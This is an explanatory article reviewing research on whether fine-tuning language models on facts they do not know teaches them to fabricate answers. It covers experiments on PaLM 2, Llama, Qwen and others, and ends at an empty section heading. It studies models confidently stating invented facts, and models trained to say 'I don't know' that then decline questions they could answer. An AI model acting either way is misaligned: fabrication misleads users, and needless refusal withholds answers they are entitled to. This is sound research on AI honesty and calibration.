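# Does fine-tuning language models on answers they do not know teach them to confabulate?

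## Training on answers a model does not know

Developers teach language models to answer questions partly by training them to reproduce good answers written by people or a stronger model. Some of those answers contain facts that the model being trained never learned. Since at least 2021, researchers have suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up.

OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations that many groups use for this kind of training, includes a question from a user who quotes a verse about the sun being up and the sky being blue and asks which song it comes from. A volunteer correctly answers "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, written by John Lennon. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, could give that answer before any fine-tuning. They asked for the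 song in five wordings and drew two answers to each. All ten answers were "Beautiful Day" by U2. The model did connect "Dear Prudence" with the Beatles in ten out of ten other answers, so it had some facts about the song, but it lacked the link from the verse to the title that the volunteer's answer depends on.

Other cases are less clear-cut. Another volunteer correctly wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy together.

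These cases are common. Becker and colleagues split 3,467 OpenAssistant answers into 64,301 separate claims, of which 39,853 required factual or procedural knowledge. They classed 20.6% of those 39,853 claims as unknown to Qwen3-4B and 19.3% as unknown to OLMo 3 7B, another open model.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and imitation

Pretraining produces a base model. An optimiser adjusts a neural network's weights over a very large body of text so that the network gets better at predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In the process, the weights come to hold many facts, which the model can produce without looking anything up. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge.

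A base model continues text, and a question is not always followed by an answer in the text it has seen. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into something that responds. The training data are now pairs of a prompt $q$ and a target answer $a$, and the optimiser minimises

$$-\sum_{t}\log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gives each token of the target a high probability. This is behaviour cloning, learning to act by copying a demonstrator's outputs. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the base model had the fact. If anything, an unfamiliar fact weighs more: a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. The volunteer may have known the song or may have looked it up. The model receives only the finished sentence, and the optimiser pushes it towards writing that sentence regardless.

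Becker and colleagues point out that each such example therefore trains the model both to respond in a certain form (directly, in a sentence or two, with a name) and to make a particular factual claim. This happens even if the developer wants to teach only the form.

The people who write the answers can't do much about this. No list exists of what a given model knows, and they often write before anyone has picked the model. Whether a fact is unknown depends on the model, so careful writing cannot remove the problem in advance. The experiments above used the same OpenAssistant answers for both Qwen and OLMo, with 8,199 unknown claims for one and 7,685 for the other. Having a stronger model write the answers doesn't help either, since it knows different facts from the model being trained.

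### Estimating what a model knows

Researchers can't read facts directly off a model's weights, so they usually test what it knows by asking it a question many times and counting the correct answers. Later work relies most on a scheme called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, using questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into short questions with short answers.

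A base model needs some prompting before it will answer, so the team put four solved questions of the same type before each question. The choice of those four affects the answer, so they repeated this with ten different sets. For each set they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5), for a total of 170 answers per question. The share that exactly matches the recorded answer estimates what they call $P_{\text{Correct}}$, which they compute separately for the greedy and the random answers. They use it to define four categories.

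| Category | Rule | Example question and correct answer | Some of the model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes, every time | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one random answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Film director, actor, musician, journalist | 17% |
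| Unknown | None of the answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

The first three categories together count as Known. This rule is generous, because one correct answer in 170 tries is enough. A model that simply guessed common occupations would eventually answer "journalist" for Scott McGrew, and the question would count as Known. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) avoided the ambiguous categories in between by keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions.

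The Unknown label errs in the other direction, because it is sometimes applied to facts the model knows. Some of these errors come from grading by exact match. Benedict is in Minnesota, so "Minnesota" would be a true answer, but it would count as wrong because it doesn't match "Hubbard County". When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed the exact match, 90 were wrong, and the other ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. The label as a whole still looks reliable, since after fine-tuning on other questions, their models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

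Long answers are harder to label as known or unknown. Becker and colleagues had a second model write the test questions for each claim, and some of those questions did not properly test the claim. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. Qwen got the year right in nine answers out of ten but sometimes named the wrong city, so the claim was labelled unknown. Of the 8,199 claims labelled unknown, 392 were supported by at least six of the ten answers. Another 1,575 were not contradicted by any answer, but too few answers clearly supported them. If neither group were counted as unknown, the unknown share would fall from 20.6% but would still be just under 16%.

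A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models, and trained a simple classifier to score candidate answers using the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. In their example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. In 1,000 tries the model occasionally wrote "Volvo" but never the recorded answer, "Volvo Buses", which the classifier ranked first.

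*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found the same gap in much larger models without looking inside them. The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the passage leading up to each fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts. Without the passage, and without written reasoning before the answer, they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not give directly. The study's standard for knowing a fact is far stricter than SliCK's. A model must get more than half its gradable answers right on each of four questions about the fact, two of which give the object and ask for the subject, so a fact could easily pass as Known in one study and fail in the other.

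So Unknown means only that the model did not produce the answer under the prompts somebody tried. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) points out that another rephrasing may turn up a correct answer but can never remove one, so any count of facts that a model cannot reach is an upper bound. In their tests, the labels stabilized after about ten rephrasings, which suggests that the bound is still informative for ordinary questions. But a set of Unknown training examples is probably a mixture. Most will be new to the model, and some, like the Volvo answer, may teach the model to say what it already stores.

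### Two errors under one word

"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact, but the term is too broad. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Others included answers in which the model had said it was unsure. For the effects of fine-tuning, the important distinction is between factual forgetting and fabrication.

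A model shows factual forgetting when, after fine-tuning, it wrongly answers a question that it answered correctly before. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented places with city-like names, such as "Bergadena", which the training data put in Greece. In their example, a model that used to place Milan in Italy may then place it in Greece too. The term describes only the model's behaviour. The fact may be gone from the weights, or it may still be stored there even though the model no longer produces it.

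Fabrication is inventing an answer to a question that the model could never answer. PaLM 2-S, for example, could not correctly answer the question about Benedict and produced Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. It did this before any fine-tuning, after a prompt containing four questions, each with a confident answer, so fine-tuning cannot be the only source of fabrication. The open question is whether fine-tuning on Unknown examples makes a model fabricate more when it might otherwise have abstained (said "I don't know" or declined to answer).

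Forgetting and fabrication need different tests. Suppose a base model can answer 60 of the 100 questions on an exam. If it gets only 50 right after fine-tuning, the lower score shows that it has forgotten some of what it could do before. Accuracy alone can't reveal fabrication, because on the other 40 questions a version that says "I don't know" and one that invents an answer each time both score zero. To measure fabrication, an experimenter has to ask questions the model cannot answer and count how often it abstains.

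Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. both define hallucination as failure on a question the model could answer before. By that definition, the much-cited finding that hallucinations rise as a model learns Unknown examples is about forgetting. Forgetting could increase without any increase in fabrication, or the reverse.

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) draws a related but different distinction, between errors that come from missing knowledge and errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge. This distinction applies to a single model at one point in time, whereas identifying forgetting requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, a model can get the Volvo question wrong despite storing the answer, and that error is neither forgetting nor clearly fabrication.

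### Confabulation and the rival explanations

In psychology, confabulation is a false report from memory by someone who has no intent to deceive. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with memory loss from frontal brain damage, who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. He then explained his four children by saying they were adopted. She also quotes a definition whose central feature is that people asked something they cannot answer give an answer "rather than saying 'I don't know'".

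The comparison is understandable because Henry's answers and the model's towns are both specific and plausible, and both were given in place of an admission of ignorance. Some researchers have adopted the word "confabulation" for models. Kim and colleagues use it for any confident model error that no rephrasing corrects, although they also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". That word is plainer, and using it avoids the assumption that the two cases share a cause.

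Three explanations compete for why fine-tuned models state falsehoods.

- **Habit.** Every fine-tuning example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the fact, an instance of what John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called "pattern completion behavior" in a talk that The Decoder reported.
- **Damage.** Learning new facts changes weights that also hold old ones, so the model starts to get wrong what it used to get right, above all where the new facts resemble the old.
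- **Pretraining.** A base model whose probabilities match its training text must still produce some falsehoods about certain kinds of fact, a limit that *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) credits to Kalai and Vempala, and later training and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" leave those errors in place.

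## The main experiment on fine-tuning with unknown facts

Each of the three explanations has to account for the same experiment. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on question sets with different numbers of Unknown examples, then tested each model on questions outside its training set.

### The design

EntityQuestions has 24 question types, which the researchers call relations, such as "Where was X born?" and "Who is X married to?". They picked 12 at random for training and testing. They dropped five of the remaining 12 that were too similar to the training types (answering where someone died may depend on knowing where they were born). They used the other seven, such as "Who founded X?", to test whether any harm would spread to question types absent from training.

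Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of question types. Only the share of Unknown examples varied, from none to all. The team trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point it reproduced every training answer. They call this convergence. They also scored the model on a separate development set after each epoch. The score usually peaked between the fifth and tenth epochs, and stopping at the peak is called early stopping.

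Because the size of the set is fixed, each added Unknown example displaces a Known one, so a lower score might only mean that the model had fewer useful examples to learn from. For each mixed set, the team therefore trained a control model on the same set with the Unknown examples removed. The Unknown examples did damage if the model trained on the mixed set scored lower than its control, and were useless but harmless if the two scored the same.

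The team considered using invented facts, which a model certainly can't know, but decided against it. A made-up person with a made-up birthplace differs from most new facts, because a model learning a new fact about someone has usually heard of the person and lacks only the detail. Giving a real person a false birthplace could overwrite a fact instead of adding one, because the model may already know the true birthplace.

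### Late learning and late harm

At early stopping, models trained on the mixed sets had almost identical accuracy to their controls. At convergence, the mixed-set models were less accurate than the controls, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. The control models lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, so long training alone didn't cause the gap.

The training curves show that the harm came late because the model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. At early stopping, it could reproduce most of the Known answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it went on to memorise mainly Unknown answers, its accuracy on the development set fell. The difference in speed makes sense if the Known examples mostly teach one general skill, giving a short answer from memory, while each new fact has to be learned separately.

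To put numbers on this, Gekhman and colleagues recorded three things after every epoch of every run: test accuracy, the number of Known examples the model had fitted ($N_{\text{Kn}}$), and the number of Unknown examples it had fitted ($N_{\text{Unk}}$). An example counts as fitted when the model gives its training answer. With $|D|$ as the size of the training set, a linear regression gave

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|},$$

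with accuracy in percent. The $R^2$ was 0.86, meaning that the two counts accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

If a model trained on a half-Unknown set has fitted all the Known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones (5% of the whole set), the regression predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42, or about 40.1%. Once the model has fitted all the Unknown examples too, the prediction is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%. The model trained on such a set scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. The predictions are therefore two to three points too low at both stages, but the predicted fall of 3.7 points is close to the observed 4.2.

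The formula is less accurate for a training set made up entirely of Unknown examples. When all of them are fitted, it predicts an accuracy of 28.6%, but the measured accuracy was 25.8%. The regression also can't establish cause by itself, because the number of fitted Unknown examples rises with training time. The evidence that they cause the decline comes from the control models, which trained for just as long and barely lost accuracy.

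The harm spread to the seven held-out question types. For example, learning where obscure places are located made the model somewhat worse at naming the founders of companies. On the held-out types, the regression had an intercept of 36.2, a gain of 3.2 for Known examples, a loss of 3.0 for Unknown ones and an $R^2$ of 0.95. The largest drops were about 6 points, compared with 14 on the question types used in training.

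Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in what it knows, which is the habit explanation. But the spread could also occur because storing new facts disturbs old ones on other subjects. Kaplan and colleagues, who reproduced the drop, attribute it to this kind of damage.

### Which examples help and which hurt

The team also trained models on each SliCK category separately and on a set that mixed the categories in their natural proportions. The table gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and then at convergence.

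| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 |
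| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 |

After fine-tuning only on Unknown examples, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping but only 55.8% at convergence. The test included 2,464 of these questions, so the model answered about 980 fewer correctly at convergence.

Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions instead roughly doubled with further training on either WeaklyKnown or Unknown examples. The base model's greedy answers to these examples were all wrong, so a model that fits thousands of them may learn to avoid its own first choice, which would help on obscure questions and hurt on easy ones. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test this. Such avoidance would be a learned habit, but a different one from answering without knowledge.

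Training on MaybeKnown examples worked better than training on HighlyKnown examples, even though HighlyKnown examples add no new facts. Accuracy was about ten points higher on MaybeKnown test questions and barely lower on HighlyKnown ones.

A likely reason is that HighlyKnown examples leave the model little to learn beyond the format, whereas training on a MaybeKnown question, such as the capital of Toledo District, teaches it to favour the correct stored answer over a competing one. The test questions were about other facts, so the model must have become better in general at retrieving what it knew. The experiment clearly shows this gain but not how it comes about. It counts against the view that fine-tuning teaches only style, since both training sets had the same format.

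*60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering* (2024) partly supports the finding. Training on facts of a given familiarity improved answers to other facts of the same familiarity, but training on relatively well-remembered facts gave the best overall results.

Training on MaybeKnown examples can also cause forgetting. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown examples. Of 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown, 3,192 fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. When they retested the model without fine-tuning it, none fell that far, so chance variation in the labels doesn't explain the loss. In LLaMA3-8B, only 381 of 34,739 HighlyKnown facts fell that far after fine-tuning. These experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

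### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also ran a small trial of a possible remedy, replacing the answer to every Unknown question in the half-Unknown training set with "I don't know".

| Training set | Stage | Share of questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Early stopping | 100% | 43.0% |
| Original answers | Convergence | 100% | 38.8% |
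| "I don't know" for Unknown | Early stopping | 58.7% | 61.8% |
| "I don't know" for Unknown | Convergence | 55.6% | 61.8% |

Some harm seems to remain despite the steady 61.8%, which covers only the questions the model answered. The model answered fewer questions at convergence, so its correct answers fell from about 36.3% to 34.4% of the whole test. That is still a smaller fall than the 4.2 points with the original answers.

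The bigger change was in the share of wrong answers. At early stopping, the model trained on the original answers got 57% of all questions wrong, while the model trained on the relabelled answers got about 22% wrong. The second model also got about seven percentage points fewer questions right. Some of that loss was probably avoidable, because it declined 41% of the questions when only 33% of the test was Unknown. So at least 8% of the test questions were Known ones that it declined, although some of these will have been WeaklyKnown questions that it would mostly have got wrong.

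The trial doesn't show why relabelling helps. Replacing the answers removes the new facts from training and also gives the model examples of abstaining, so an improvement would follow from either the damage explanation or the habit explanation.

### Limits and later replications

Gekhman and colleagues used test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. They reasoned that no training example supplies the answer to a test question, so any difference between two models must come mostly from facts that the base model knew. This reasoning is sound for forgetting, but the experiment had little chance of detecting a rise in fabrication. The model trained on the half-Unknown set with the original answers already answered every test question at early stopping, so further training could not make it answer more of them.

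The answers were only a few words long, and the training data contained no other tasks. The experiment tested only one model, from 2023. Other groups have since found the effect in newer models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, where Kaplan and colleagues measured drops of 11 to 15 points on HighlyKnown facts.

The requirement for long training has less support from later work. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models for a single epoch on 1,920 EntityQuestions examples. On the facts it knew best, LLaMA-3-70B scored 72.1% after training on facts it had never produced, compared with 89.8% after training on well-known facts. Training on facts that the model had got right between a quarter and half of the time gave the best average across all levels of familiarity, which is similar to the MaybeKnown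 result.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found harm just as early with invented facts. They first used further pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth years, death years, university subjects and universities of 2,000 fictional people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. When they replaced all the birth-year examples with ones about people new to the model, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on the other three question types fell only a little. Across the four types, making one type entirely unknown cut accuracy on that type by about half.

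This loss was about half after one epoch and still about half after 3, 5 and 20, although the model had learned about 50% of the new facts after 3 epochs and more than 95% after 20. That is hard to reconcile with the regression from PaLM 2-S, in which harm grows with each new fact learned. Two larger models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B, lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy on the affected type after one epoch. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 37% in a repeat that used real EntityQuestions facts instead of fictional people.

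Keeping some known examples of the affected type in the training set reduced the harm considerably. This may help explain why early stopping protected PaLM 2-S, since every question type in the mixed sets included Known examples. It can't be the whole explanation, because the set with only Unknown examples also did little harm to HighlyKnown facts at early stopping. How well the model had learned the tested facts may also matter. Dang and colleagues had shown their model some of the test biographies in as few as five wordings.

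Unlike PaLM 2-S, a model that already abstains can show whether fine-tuning reduces refusals. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refused 3,189 of their 21,036 questions before fine-tuning. Training on 500 unknown facts, each paired with a known one, turned 802 of the model's 2,732 HighlyKnown facts into Unknown ones, so forgetting occurred here too. Refusals disappeared with far fewer training facts. The model refused 758 questions after training on one unknown fact and none after training on ten. It also refused none after training on one unknown fact and ten known ones, so a handful of direct answers may be enough to stop a model from abstaining, even when it already knows nearly all of them.

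## The view that fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering without knowing

Llama-3.1's sudden loss of refusals makes sense if fine-tuning mainly teaches a way of responding. Ten examples are too few to change much of a model's knowledge, but they may be enough to teach it to answer questions directly.

### Schulman's argument

Schulman made the best-known case for this explanation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 lecture for Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department. According to The Decoder, he described a base model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads from the graph and puts the result into words. If the model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of Star Wars, and that fact is already in its graph, it learns only to report what it has stored. If it is trained to answer "Solo"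 when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but that fact is not in its graph, it can learn to produce a title whenever someone asks for one, even though the training answer was correct.

Schulman also warned that training can teach a model to withhold information. The clearest case is training it to reply "I don't know" to a question it could have answered.

Leo Gao had described the underlying problem in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, for any system that learns by copying someone better informed. Let $x$ be what both of them can see, $z$ what only the demonstrator knows, and $a$ the demonstrator's action. The system has to predict $a$ from $x$ alone, and the best it can do is to average over everything $z$ might be:

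$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z).$$

Sampling from this distribution gives the same results as guessing a value of $z$ and then treating the guess as an observation. In the Han Solo case, $z$ is the title. The model draws a title it rates as plausible and states it as confidently as a volunteer who knew the film. Gao's main worry was that nothing in the output marks the title as a guess. A well-informed demonstrator also rarely asks for help, so a system that copies one will rarely ask, even when it needs help.

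Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, restates Schulman's case in a widely read note, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing a story. He argues that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know might simply memorise it. He considers this harmless but of little use, because developers want the model to handle questions outside the training set. Or the model might generalise and learn to make something up, so on this view more effective fine-tuning makes the problem worse.

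The argument applies to the common practice of training a small model on the output of a large one. Schulman predicted that this would make the small model hallucinate more. Goldberg adds that the small model may also copy the large model's refusals, and so decline questions it could have answered.

Both men suggested reinforcement learning as a remedy. In this method, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Schulman said a model can learn phrases such as "I'm not sure" by copying examples, but needs scores to learn when to use them. He thought this was feasible because models seem able to estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer.

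A reader of Goldberg's note objected that OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, reported fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after reinforcement learning. But that paper counted hallucinations on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text. Goldberg had expressly excluded those tasks, so the figures don't refute him, though he offered no experiment of his own.

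### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) presented a more exact version a year later, along with experiments, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. In their account, the base model already links a familiar question to its answer, and fine-tuning can use that link. An unfamiliar question has no such link, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer unfamiliar questions tend to get.

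Suppose it can't tell the unfamiliar examples apart at all. It must then give every one of them the same distribution of answers, $P$. If $q(y)$ is the share of these examples whose target answer is $y$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log P(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P).$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of $q$, does not depend on the model. The second measures how far $P$ is from $q$ and reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal. So the model does best by reproducing the overall distribution of target answers among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and hypothesize that a model learns it during fine-tuning and falls back on it when later asked about something unfamiliar.

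For example, a model might be trained on ten questions that each ask which country a village is in, none of which it can answer. The target answer is France for five questions, Poland for three and Peru for two. The table compares four ways of responding to all ten.

| Response to every question | Average loss |
|---|---|
| France 50%, Poland 30%, Peru 20% | 1.03 |
| Each country with equal probability | 1.10 |
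| France 98%, the other two 1% each | 2.31 |
| "I don't know" 50%, France 25%, Poland 15%, Peru 10% | 1.72 |

The first row is the blind guess. The last row is a more honest response, but training penalises it because "I don't know" is never a target, so any probability given to it raises the loss. If all ten targets were "I don't know", the best response would be to say so every time, with a loss of zero, even though the model would know no more about the villages.

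Real models have more information than this. Even when a question is unfamiliar, a model can infer from its wording whether to name a country or a profession, and it will probably answer "Poland" if asked about a village with a Polish-sounding name. Its guess then follows the training targets for questions it treats as similar, which also makes the guess more convincing.

The idea grew out of work on neural networks without pretraining. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on inputs less and less like the training data. The outputs drifted towards the single answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network gave it for every input. In smaller experiments on digits and photographs, the team traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced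 weaker signals, so constants built into the network determined the output. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs designed to fool a network. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in a fine-tuned language model. A pretrained model should also fall back only on the fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to it, rather than on its whole training set as a network without pretraining does.

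### Changing only the unfamiliar answers

The 2024 experiments test that prediction on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. The team varied the target answers to unfamiliar questions, kept the other training details fixed, and observed how the models responded to increasingly unfamiliar new questions.

They fine-tuned two models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. In the first model's training data, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D among both familiar and unfamiliar examples. In the second's, the familiar examples were still even, but half the unfamiliar ones had the target B and half had C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C, even when the correct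 answer was A or D.

The first model's results rule out the possibility that Llama 2 favors B and C whenever it is unsure. The second model's results also help to show which training examples matter. Half of the training examples were familiar and half unfamiliar, so B and C were each the answer in 37.5% of the whole set, and A and D in 12.5% each. A model that fell back on the answer frequencies of the whole set would have kept giving A and D a combined 25% of the probability.

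With TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the team compared three ways of labelling the same kind of data.

| Labels in training | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer if familiar, "I don't know" if unfamiliar | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |

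The first model invented answers even though its training data contained only correct ones, so correct data doesn't prevent invention. The second model started from the same base model but declined to answer, so ignorance alone doesn't force a model to invent. Frequent exposure to "I don't know" doesn't explain the second model's behavior, because the third model saw the phrase just as often and learned to say it at a steady rate, whether or not the question was familiar. The third model's training included "I don't know" as the reply to some questions it could answer, so it also declined some such questions in the test, which is the withholding that Schulman and Goldberg warned about.

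The second model could have succeeded only if something in Llama 2 distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which the blind-guess account assumes. Without such a signal, a model would have to treat all questions alike, as the third model did.

"Unfamiliar" is a looser term here than Unknown. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if the base model got more than six of 12 sampled answers wrong, so it might have got five right. On MMLU the cut-off was a probability of about 70% for the correct letter. Many of these questions would count as Known under SliCK. The experiments show that the answers attached to unfamiliar examples control how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer, which is the core of the habit account. But they lack a comparison with the base model's own rate of invention, so they leave open how much ordinary fine-tuning adds to a tendency the base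 model already has.

A more recent experiment used data closer to everyday training data. Becker and colleagues built three versions of a training set from OpenAssistant. Each version rewrote the same 1,777 answers and contained 302 refusals. The versions differed only in which factual claims the answers kept. One kept claims unknown to Qwen3-4B, one kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and one kept only known claims. Becker and colleagues then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people.

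| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Share of claims supported, where the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet only one refused often. A habit of blind guessing would naturally explain this abrupt change. When many of the training answers contain claims the model doesn't know, most of the examples that go beyond its knowledge are confident prose, and the 302 refusals are a small minority. Once those claims are removed, refusals are almost the only responses to ignorance left in the training data. This also explains why raising the share of known claims from none to half made so little difference.

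Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the answers differed in length. Known claims are more common than unknown ones, so answers in the all-known version averaged 16.5 claims, against 12.6 in the all-unknown version. Longer answers seem unlikely to teach a model to refuse, though. The all-known model's gain also came with fewer supported claims in its biographies, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the half-known model.

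### When guessing pays

The blind-guess argument also holds if the model learns from rewards rather than by copying. The best response to unfamiliar questions is then the one that earns the highest average reward across all of them, and which response that is depends on the reward for abstaining.

Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

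$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

from answering. If abstaining earns 0, answering pays only when $5p - 3 > 0$, which means a confidence above 60%. A random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time and earns −1.75 on average, so a model that has no idea should abstain. If abstaining earns −3, the same as a mistake, the random choice is the better bet. Even a hopeless guess earns −3 at worst, so guessing never loses.

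On both MMLU and TriviaQA, models that earned 0 for abstaining abstained more often as the questions became less familiar, while those that earned −3 for abstaining guessed more often. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore not enough to prevent confabulation. Goldberg expected the model to learn to avoid made-up answers because they would score badly in the long run, but this works only if they score worse than an admission of ignorance. An exam that gives a wrong answer and a blank the same mark also rewards guessing.

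Goldberg also foresaw that a model that never answers "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so he suggested teaching the phrase by supervised fine-tuning first. Kang and colleagues did this. Before receiving any rewards, their MMLU model already chose a fifth option, abstaining, half of the time, and their TriviaQA model answered "I don't know" 40% of the time. The problem has persisted. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites later work that varied the reward for abstaining and again reported limits on what models try out in open-ended tasks.

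Developers often train a second language model, called a reward model, to judge answers and supply the rewards. It too will have to judge unfamiliar claims, and its training data can bias how it does so. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The reward model learned to favor unfamiliar answers in general when all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were correct, and to reject them when they were all incorrect.

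This matters for longer texts, where nobody can check every claim by hand. The team trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had learned facts Llama 2 had not. This reward model greatly overrated texts on unfamiliar subjects. The team trained a second one on Llama 2's own texts. Those were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the second reward model learned to give texts on those subjects lower scores. The table gives the average share of true facts in each method's texts.

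| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus rewards from the model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Plus rewards from the model trained on Llama 2's texts | 64% | 80% |

The plot summaries show the habit in prose. After supervised fine-tuning on opening sentences from Wikipedia, the model described *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson, as the story of a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. Its summaries of obscure titles were about as detailed as those of famous ones but much less accurate. When trained with the suspicious reward model, it wrote only that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films with puppets. This was slightly wrong, since the show was a television programme, but the model no longer invented a plot.

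### Facts the model used to know

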